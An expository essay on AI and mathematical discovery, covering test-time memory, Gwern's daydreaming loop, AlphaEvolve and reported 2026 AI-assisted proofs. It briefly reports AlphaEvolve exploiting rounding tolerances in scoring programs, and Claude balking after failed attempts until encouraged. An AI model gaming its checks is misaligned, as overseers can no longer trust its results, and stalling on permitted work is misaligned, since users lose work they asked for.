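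A better record might have supplied the last part too. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the search from TTT-Discover but replaced the training with notes. The model periodically writes down practical lessons, such as why programs crashed, and the ideas that raised a score. Later prompts include the lessons, and half of the attempts also get an instruction, usually to apply one of the ideas. With the same OpenAI model, this method reached 0.380862 on the Erdős problem, slightly better than TTT-Discover. Notes did better than weight updates on all five mathematical tasks tested, across two search methods, and used about 83% to 85% less computation.

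The margins were small, and Liu and colleagues took the scores for weight updates from the earlier papers instead of rerunning them, so luck may explain some of the difference. Their tasks also suit notes unusually well, because the solutions are programs with an exact score, and a lesson about a program is much easier to write down than a lesson about playing the saxophone. Neither experiment tested whether a model builds up experience from one project to the next, since TTT-Discover trains it for only one problem.

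### The dispute over learning on the job

In December 2025 Patel pointed out that the companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI with the general abilities of a person isn't close. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, had agreed with Patel that models' inability to learn this way was a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

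In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026, Amodei answered that training environments aren't meant to cover every skill, any more than pretraining covers every sentence. He said that a model trained in enough varied environments learns to handle tasks it hasn't seen, and can then learn the details of a job from the text it is given. Amodei thought these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for AI to match a country of geniuses, and saw a good chance that companies would also solve continual learning within a year or two.

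Amodei pointed out that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new employee might take six months to understand a large program, while a model can read it. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the program serves as an external memory, and few other jobs have one. He also doubted that models could use much longer texts well. Amodei blamed that difficulty on companies training models on shorter texts than they later ask them to handle, and considered it an engineering problem.

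Amodei said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, which is about right. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish them in just over six days. An editor six months into the job has worked about 130 days, though most of those days probably contained little worth recording.

The mathematical results of 2026 mostly support Amodei. Models with fixed weights have solved famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, so amnesia alone can't explain a lack of discoveries. Mathematics does resemble programming in the way Patel described. A model can write down an intermediate result it has proved, and the result stays true for whoever reads it next. A laboratory's knowledge of which recipes need an extra adjustment is harder to pass on this way.

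Companies also changed the weights by training several new generations of models between 2023 and 2026, partly by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts at hard problems. So the models did learn from experience, but only when a company trained them again. While its weights are fixed, a model can use this week's experience next week only if somebody, or the model itself, has written it down.

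### Gwern's background loop

Gwern's second claim starts from the way ideas turn up when people are thinking about something else. The idea for *LLM Daydreaming* itself came while Gwern was writing about the aesthetics of video games. Neuroscientists have found that a set of brain regions, the default mode network, becomes more active when a person isn't concentrating on a task. Gwern suspects that the brain spends such time comparing memories, and sketches an equivalent for models:

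1. A program draws two facts or concepts at random from a store.
2. A model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a hypothesis.
3. A critic, which can be the same model with another prompt, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where it can later pair them with others.

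The loop only needs to combine two things at a time, because a stored link between two facts can later be paired with a third. Gwern offers this as an example of a possible answer and doesn't claim to know how the brain does it.

Nearly all pairs produce no useful idea, so the loop is expensive. Gwern roughly guesses, based on people, that background thought would cost at most 20 times as much as the requested work, though the same passage also mentions a hundredfold increase. Neither figure is a measurement. Few customers would pay 20 times more for an occasional new idea, so Gwern expects AI companies to run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on what it finds.

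Even so, a large company could examine a great many pairs of concepts. Suppose each answer of 1,000 tokens comes with 20,000 tokens of background thought, and examining a pair takes 1,000 tokens. A service that gives a billion answers a day could then examine 20 billion pairs daily, enough to cover every pair of medical concepts more than 40 times. Computing power would be a smaller obstacle than poor judgment in picking out the good pairs.

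One might expect the loop to run out of good pairs. Gwern replies with a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which an innovation is a recipe that combines ingredients. With $n$ ingredients there are $2^n$ possible recipes. If their values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of $K$ recipes is worth about $\ln K$, and here

$$\ln 2^n \approx 0.69\,n.$$

Each new ingredient therefore adds as much as the one before, even though the best recipe gets harder and harder to beat.

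But this result assumes that somebody evaluates every recipe, and 100 ingredients make about $10^{30}$ recipes. A loop that examines only pairs has about $n^2/2$ candidates, so doubling the number of ingredients raises the best value by only about 1.4. Storing the successful pairs could make up for this if there are enough of them. A new entry in a store of $n$ creates $n$ new pairs, so if a share $p$ of pairs is good, the entry leads to about $np$ more. With 30,000 entries, that is three if one pair in 10,000 is good, and the search speeds up, but only 0.3 if one in 100,000 is good, and the search dies out. Either way, a critic that passes 1% of bad pairs would also let in about 300 bad ideas for every new entry, and these would lead to more bad ideas. Gwern recognises this danger and asks whether something more reliable should review ideas before the program stores them.

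### What breaks and sleep do for people

Psychologists have studied the human side of Gwern's comparison. In 2009 Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies in which people set a problem aside and came back to it. Breaks improved performance by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. They helped most with tasks that have many possible answers, such as listing uses for a brick. Breaks filled with demanding work helped less, which fits Gwern's observation that stray ideas stop coming during intense concentration.

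A break can help even without background thinking. People may just forget a wrong approach they were stuck on, and starting a new conversation can do the same for a model.

The evidence on sleep is mixed. In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues gave people number puzzles with a hidden shortcut, and 59% found it after a night's sleep, compared with 23% after the same time awake. Célia Lacaux and colleagues reported in 2021 that a few moments of the lightest sleep were enough and that deeper sleep removed the benefit, but a 2025 experiment with a different task found more benefit from deeper sleep. In two 2018 studies, which used riddles and magic tricks among other problems, sleep helped no more than time awake. The best evidence for background work is a 2019 experiment by Kristin Sanders and colleagues, who gave people puzzles paired with sounds and replayed some of the sounds while they slept.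 The next day people solved 32% of the unsolved puzzles whose sounds had been replayed and 21% of the others.

All these people had already worked on the problem, whereas Gwern's loop is supposed to connect facts that nobody has asked about. A 2019 diary study of physicists and professional writers comes closer to that case. About a fifth of their best ideas came while they were doing something else and thinking about something unrelated. Idle thought seems useful to people, but most of the ideas in the study came without it.

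### Attempts to run the loop

Some people had tried parts of the loop before Gwern described it. Smus's *AI note garden* describes an early experiment with GPT-3 in which a script picked two of his notes at random and looked for a connection. The results were often nonsense.

Goedecke's *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* gives a more useful account, based on five models from 2025. The first step was to gather random facts, but when he repeatedly asked a model for one, it kept returning to the same small set, so he had to collect facts by subject himself. The links models proposed between facts were also vague. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might suggest a touch screen that uses "the networked nature of mycelium", without explaining how it would work.

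The results improved when Goedecke limited the store to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem from a field he knew well enough to tell good ideas from bad. It then produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. But he was now asking a question and judging the answers himself, in place of the idle thought and the critic.

zby, in *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, tested whether models released before Gwern's essay could invent the loop if they had the right concepts to combine. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did so in some of their highest-scoring essays. This shows that the models could make the connection, but a person who knew the answer had chosen the concepts, much as the designers of earlier search programs knew that they were looking for magnesium. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system that moves between a dreaming stage, which produces strange combinations,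 and a judging stage, which picks out the coherent ones. Only some of its runs produced good ideas.

These projects were small and reported promising ideas, not tested discoveries, so they show little about what a large company could get from the loop with a better model and critic. The famous proofs of 2026 don't show this either, because people had asked for them. A stated problem can prompt a model to compare two facts. When nobody suspects a link, something still has to choose which facts to compare, and Goedecke's experience suggests that choosing at random works poorly.

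## May 2025 to November 2026: open problems solved where answers can be checked

Gwern's loop needs a critic that rarely accepts a bad idea. In parts of mathematics and computing, a short program can serve as that critic, and the first new results from language models came from scaffolds built around such a program.

### A model proposes and a program scores

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, the first widely known system of this kind, in December 2023, four months after Patel put his question to Amodei. Its main result concerns a puzzle familiar from the card game Set. The game has 81 cards, each with four features such as colour and shape, and each feature has three values. Three cards match if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection without a match has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows how large a collection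 without a match can be. The largest that people had found had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512.

The researchers wrote most of the program, which takes the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a match with those already kept. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Over millions of attempts, the scaffold ran each version of the function, counted the cards it kept, and put some of the best versions into the next prompt with a request for a better one. The answer is easy to check because exactly one third card completes a match with any two cards, and 512 cards form only 130,816 pairs.

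AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It used stronger models, could rewrite whole programs, and needed thousands of attempts where FunSearch had needed millions. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. The scaffold picks some earlier versions and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
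3. A Gemini model proposes changes.
4. The scoring program runs the new version.
5. The scaffold stores the best versions, along with some unusual ones so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the usual way takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that took fewer than 49 and could also be reused on blocks, until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48.

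It didn't write down the method directly. A method with $r$ multiplications is equivalent to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional table $T$ into $r$ simple pieces:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_k \otimes v_k \otimes w_k.$$

The researchers supplied an ordinary program that starts with random pieces and adjusts them until they nearly add up to $T$. AlphaEvolve improved this program, for instance by changing how it used random noise. The scoring program rounded the numbers in the pieces, checked whether the rounded pieces added up to exactly $T$, and gave a higher score for a smaller $r$.

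For matrices with 4,096 rows, applying the new method recursively through six levels takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve didn't improve on the already known methods that need far fewer multiplications for astronomically large matrices. Mathematicians soon adapted the new method to work without complex numbers.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Cunningham says people can quickly adapt such systems to almost any problem that has a score, whereas earlier systems like AlphaFold did a single job. But much of the human expertise goes into the scoring program. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later that year, they had to close loopholes in their scoring programs, because the system would exploit a tolerance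 for rounding errors if it could.

AlphaEvolve mostly extended known methods. It also needs a way to score partial success, so that an algorithm with 49 multiplications can lead to one with 48. A half-finished proof has no such score. The results of 2026 came mainly from models that had been trained on problems with checkable answers and could write long arguments themselves.

### Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture

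The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists online. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant that he personally knew of no solution, and that the model had found existing papers containing solutions. From early 2026 models did solve some problems that had no known solution, though mathematicians recognized the wider meaning of one such solution only later. For example, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro gave a negative answer to a question that is also on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems.

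Some people concluded that Erdős's problems were trivial and that nobody had seriously tried them. Bloom answered on 16 April with a list of ten important ones. About a month later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled one of the ten, the unit distance conjecture.

The problem asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well if one picks the distance cleverly. In a large grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1, eight at distance $\sqrt5$ (a knight's move in chess) and 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into 1. Larger grids have room for distances with even more neighbours, and in 1946 Erdős showed that the number of pairs can grow like

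$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}.$$

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive number.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, with $\varepsilon$ about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. At that value, $n^\varepsilon$ reaches 2 only when $n$ has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits. Nobody could draw an arrangement of that many points, but the conjecture is still false because it was about the rate of growth.

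The grid's points correspond to the numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Some primes split into factors in this number system, such as $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$, and these factors produce the many equal distances. Erdős kept the number system and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used number systems of ever higher degree, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. The numbers in such a system form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, which can be thought of as many planes at once. The model showed that a great many steps between lattice points have length exactly 1 in every plane. Projecting the lattice points in a bounded region onto a single plane therefore gives a set in which very many pairs are one unit apart.

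No program scored the model's attempts as it worked. According to Campfyre's *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*, the proof came from a single prompt, a machine-reworded version of Erdős's question. Arul Shankar, a mathematician who studied the model's written reasoning, noticed that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although nearly every specialist thought the conjecture was true. It tried many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. People at OpenAI used another of the company's models to improve the presentation. Daniel Litt and other outside mathematicians then checked the proof by reading it. The version by Alon and colleagues takes only a few pages, and Will Sawin simplified the choice of primes.

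People had missed it partly because the obvious first step yields no improvement. Sawin shows that replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so someone who tried this would have concluded that the choice of system doesn't matter. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had thought of letting the degree grow, but that is hard to control and often fails. According to Bloom, a single mathematician would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in other number systems, and enough knowledge of the relevant theory to see that the tools existed.

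Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they later spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group. She also warns that a success like this doesn't show how often AI has produced a wrong proof, and says the model's paper didn't cite closely related earlier work.

Timothy Gowers tried to measure how hard the discovery was. Suppose an expert could rebuild a proof in time $t$ after receiving $k$ bits of hints. Finding the hints by trial and error means going through up to $2^k$ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly

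$$2^k + t.$$

For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests hints such as "look for a counterexample", "generalize the best known construction" and "let the degree grow". These are short and mostly generic, so he suspects that $k$ was fairly small. He guesses that it was much larger for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which used several surprising ideas. Gowers had first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, which would have taken a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample.

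The result clearly joined distant fields, but with existing tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced another counterexample, this time to a conjecture from 1939. It concerns maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, such as

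$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks area near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\, v)$ undoes it. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant can be undone by another polynomial map. Alpöge and Claude found that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

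Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Finding one is much harder. Three polynomials of degree 5 in three variables have 168 coefficients, and even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{80}$ maps to try. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. People accepted the answer at once because it was easy to check, but that doesn't explain how the model came to try that map.

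### Two results about the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic announced two results in 2026 that people easily confuse. Both concern the Riemann zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex values of $s$. The points where the function is zero control how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Leaving aside some that are well understood, the Riemann hypothesis puts all these zeros on one vertical line.

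The first result, from August, raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is the "Riemann result" in METR's August survey of discoveries.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Claude was then reluctant to go on and replied, in effect, that more confidence wouldn't produce a proof. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Over the next day and a half, Claude directed about 60 copies of itself. It told them to test each idea on similar functions for which the hypothesis is known to be false, because an argument that also "proved" the hypothesis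 for those functions had to be wrong.

One subagent had instructions, which Claude had written, to limit a certain negative quantity. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) documents its three and a half hours of work. The approach led nowhere, so the subagent tried counting the positive part instead. The zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. If a stretch contains $N$ zeros, with $s$ on the line and $p$ pairs off it, then

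$$s + 2p = N.$$

The subagent's calculation from the primes gave a second condition:

$$s + p \ge \tfrac{3}{4}N.$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that $p$ is at most a quarter of $N$, so at least half of the zeros are on the line. Claude initially judged this to be probably wrong, since people had needed 80 years to reach about 42%. It had three new subagents each check the argument for a different kind of mistake, and none found a fatal one. Another subagent then improved the method to reach two thirds, and a better test function raised the figure to 67.2%.

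The argument combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with a recent line of work by other number theorists. Claude searched the literature and found nobody who had combined them before, so this is the kind of connection Patel asked about, though within a single specialty. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper. Another employee worked with Claude to write the proof in Lean. The subagent wasn't looking for a share of zeros when it found one, although Scientific American describes Claude as giving up on the hypothesis and turning to a similar-sounding question. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT calls this interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

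Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November uses a different approach, and an expert had a much larger part in it. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem eventually. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Alpöge's timeline, which starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

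The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for a simpler version of the hypothesis, where the task is to limit how many solutions an equation has. One builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and so flat there that each solution counts as $M$ zeros. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros in all, so

$$\text{number of solutions} \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

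If $D$ is 1,200, there can be up to 1,200 solutions when $M$ is 1, but only 12 when $M$ is 100. This is hard to carry over to the primes because one tests flatness by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. By chaining many of them together, they could make each one take the place of an extra repeated zero. Claude suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or a thousand links when $X$ is a million. Alpöge singles this out as a step that would astonish other mathematicians. He says he guided the work to the right setting, where two ideas from a simpler problem could combine, and that Claude then went far ahead of him. He also says he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof relies on.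 So the strategy was largely his, and most of the technical invention seems to have been Claude's. The proof uses methods from across number theory in a way that appears to be new.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. People can know that the theorem is true without reading the code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes further checks that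 found no errors. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI's successes can no longer be explained, as the earlier results could, by saying that it solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. When asked shortly before the result, Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

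### Other results of autumn 2026

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours but built on earlier human research. A dispute over credit followed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). On the day that Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

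On 24 November OpenAI released two results about linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under many simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best one is at a corner. The classic simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners. For instance, a 20-dimensional cube has over a million corners, but no two are more than 20 edges apart. OpenAI's AI found solids for which the conjecture fails, and Lean accepted the proof. So no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method fast in every case.

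The other result was a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts called these the two big open problems of the field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Together, the results imply that a fast algorithm exists but can't simply walk along the edges of the original solid.

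A day earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. It runs in linear time, meaning its running time grows in direct proportion to the number of possible cables. Computer scientists had known since 1995 how to reach this speed using random choices, but not without them. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The gain is theoretical, because the best earlier method was already within a tiny factor of this speed on any map that could exist. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as possible, without knowing how fast that was. The new result implies that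 theirs also runs in linear time.

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November. An internal Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. Lattice cryptography protects messages using problems about grids in hundreds of dimensions, and governments are adopting it because those problems should be hard for quantum computers to solve. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For example, a running time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ would mean $2^{100}$ steps for $n = 1{,}024$, which is enormous but far fewer than the $2^{1024}$ steps of an algorithm that takes $2^n$. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack doesn't break the two main US standards, though it expects the attack to improve.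 Lean can confirm that the algorithm works as stated, but people had to judge what it means for systems in use.

### What a checked answer leaves out

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a September 2026 declaration, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it. A company that optimises for solving problems may produce little of that understanding.

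The cases support them to different degrees. Bloom thinks the unit distance proof taught mathematicians that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected. But it gave them no new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. Alpöge joked that a written version had passed 250,000 pages, and he thinks the argument still needs explaining and simplifying. Rubinstein has begun a readable guide with the help of several AI models. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and still assumes thirteen steps without proving them. Lean has checked the whole proof, so these steps aren't gaps in it, but they give a fair idea of how much people still have to explain.

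### Which explanations the cases refute

The unit distance proof is even stronger evidence than the Riemann proof against Wyeth's early view that language models can't do original research, because it came from one prompt, with no expert steering the model. Once Lean has checked a famous theorem, the long argument that RAND expected can now only be about credit, because the result's truth and importance are already settled.

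Amodei's explanation, that the models of 2023 lacked skill, has held up well, except that he expected biology to benefit early. The view that next-word prediction rewarded the wrong things has also held up well, since success came first where rewards are easiest to define. These cases can't show which explanation is better.

The unit distance result narrows the second explanation. A verifier guided AlphaEvolve at every step, but the model that disproved the conjecture had to judge for itself which of its ideas to pursue. If training on checkable answers gave it that judgement, a verifier may matter more during training than during use. The weak results on judging research ideas are a reason to doubt that such judgement carries over to subjects without verifiers.

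Tabarrok's suggestion that nobody had asked properly is partly right. Wood makes the same point about human experts, and Sumner got a result by refusing to accept Claude's first failure. But people had also given famous problems to earlier models, and encouraging those models didn't produce proofs. Asking well seems to have helped only once the models were strong enough.

The evidence is mixed on Wolf's complaint that models are too compliant. OpenAI's model went against a belief that almost every specialist held, but Claude had apparently learned from its training text how hard the Riemann hypothesis was, and it needed encouragement before it would try seriously. Wolf cared most about new questions, and his doubt about those still holds, because people had posed nearly all of these problems long before. Even the subagent that went beyond its instructions improved the answer to an old question.

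There are still too many combinations to try, but Claude could fail 650 times because rejecting a failed attempt took only computing time. None of these cases needed a laboratory, so they don't show how much a shortage of experiments holds back other sciences.

These results provide little evidence so far about whether models can form new concepts. The unit distance proof used existing tools, as Bubeck said. The chain of theta lifts is a better candidate for a new concept, but mathematicians have had the proof for only two weeks and still have to find out whether the idea is useful for anything else.

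## Discoveries that nobody requested, credited or noticed

Companies announced the famous proofs of 2026, so those results were hard to miss. Other discoveries may be missing from the public record because people never asked a model for them, used them without mentioning the model, or didn't notice that an answer contained something new. If any of these happened often in 2023 and 2024, the models of those years were better at discovery than they looked.

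### One prompt on a Monday afternoon

Tabarrok quipped on Marginal Revolution that nobody had asked the models for their discoveries. This makes most sense as a claim that the models would have made discoveries if asked. To show that, someone has to give a model a plain request, with no hint of the answer, and get a new result.

On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro one of Erdős's problems. He did not know the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model returned a proof after about 80 minutes. The problem, number 1196 on Thomas Bloom's list, dates from 1966. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had tried it and got stuck.

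People were making thousands of attempts on Erdős's problems, so one success could have been luck. As a check, the research group Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and asked it not to search the internet, according to the discussion on the page for Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*. Eight runs produced claimed proofs, by somewhat different routes, and one of the other two stopped after two minutes, possibly because of a bug. Even if a few of the eight proofs have errors, the original success wasn't a fluke. Anyone with a subscription to that model could probably have obtained a proof by asking for one.

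An expert's request can pass a wrong turn on to the model. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves and taken a slight wrong turn at the first one. Lichtman's plan led to a hard problem about integrals in many dimensions, which he had periodically raised with contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with mixed results. Price had no plan, so he gave the model the original question.

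METR has collected other cases of generic prompts. Engineers at Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asking it to find a security flaw in a program. Some of the engineers had no security training, yet they had a working attack by the next morning. The company Hiverge said its speed record for training a small image-recognition model had not required expertise in the subject.

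METR warns that such accounts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. In Price's case, the prompt needed no expertise, but almost every other step did. Erdős and two colleagues had posed the question, and Bloom had put it on a public list. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who occasionally worked with Price, saw that the answer was special and alerted specialists, who then had to work out what it meant.

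Lists of open problems don't include connections that nobody suspects. Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, suggested that people might not have built the scaffold for drawing such ideas out of a model, having put far more work into scaffolds for writing code. The small experiments with random pairs of facts don't settle whether he was right.

For stated problems, it is still easy to test the claim that older models made few discoveries because nobody asked them to. Developers released the weights of several models in 2023 and 2024, and those weights haven't changed, so anyone could give these models problem 1196 and the other problems that newer models solved from one prompt. Ten failures on a problem would prove little, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time fails ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Several hundred failures would show that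 the lack of a request wasn't what had kept the model from solving it.

### Papers that leave the model out

Only a saved conversation or an author's admission can prove that a model contributed to a paper that doesn't mention it. Comparing what authors disclose with what they leave unstated gives a rough idea of how common such contributions are.

For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a model to search for disclosures of AI use in all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted to the main public archive between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share disclosing any use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. The share disclosing help with the mathematics itself, such as constructing or verifying a proof, rose from 1.39% to 14.09%. These papers named 717 open problems and, according to their authors, fully resolved 510 of them. Nobody has checked all of those claims. Authors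 may also have become more willing to disclose AI use, so the rise doesn't show how fast use grew.

In September, Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University read a week's preprints in two fields himself and wrote to the authors. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, reports these counts:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
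| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| The authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |

Eighty-five of the papers have no statement on whether AI helped with the mathematics. If the statements in the other papers are accurate, the true share with such help is between 35%, if none of the 85 had it, and 91%, if all of them did. The true number is therefore at most 2.6 times the number disclosed.

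One author told De Bie that AI had found a link the author had never noticed between their own doctoral thesis and another of their papers. This is a small example of what Patel was asking about, and it became known because somebody sent an email.

Authors have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues but still hesitate to mention it in a paper. They gain almost nothing by disclosing it, and a reader may conclude that the ideas came from the model. Disclosure would do them little harm if everyone did it, but each author prefers to let others go first. They hesitate most when AI helped to shape the strategy of a proof, which is also the help that matters most for counting discoveries.

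Some proposals for judging papers could make this worse. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) wants evaluators to give no credit for whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did the work by hand. Authors would gain nothing by hiding AI's help if evaluators tested every step, but a busy referee is more likely to discount what the authors have admitted. Even authors who are willing to disclose AI's help have no settled convention for crediting it. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who learns that a student coauthor has mostly been pasting the researcher's emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The student should be removed as an author, but it would feel strange to call the paper the work of one person.

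Mandatory AI disclosures would help, and Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, urges journals and conferences to require detailed ones. Even required disclosures can be uninformative. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that 64% of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR had a disclosure, but 95 submissions contained the same one.

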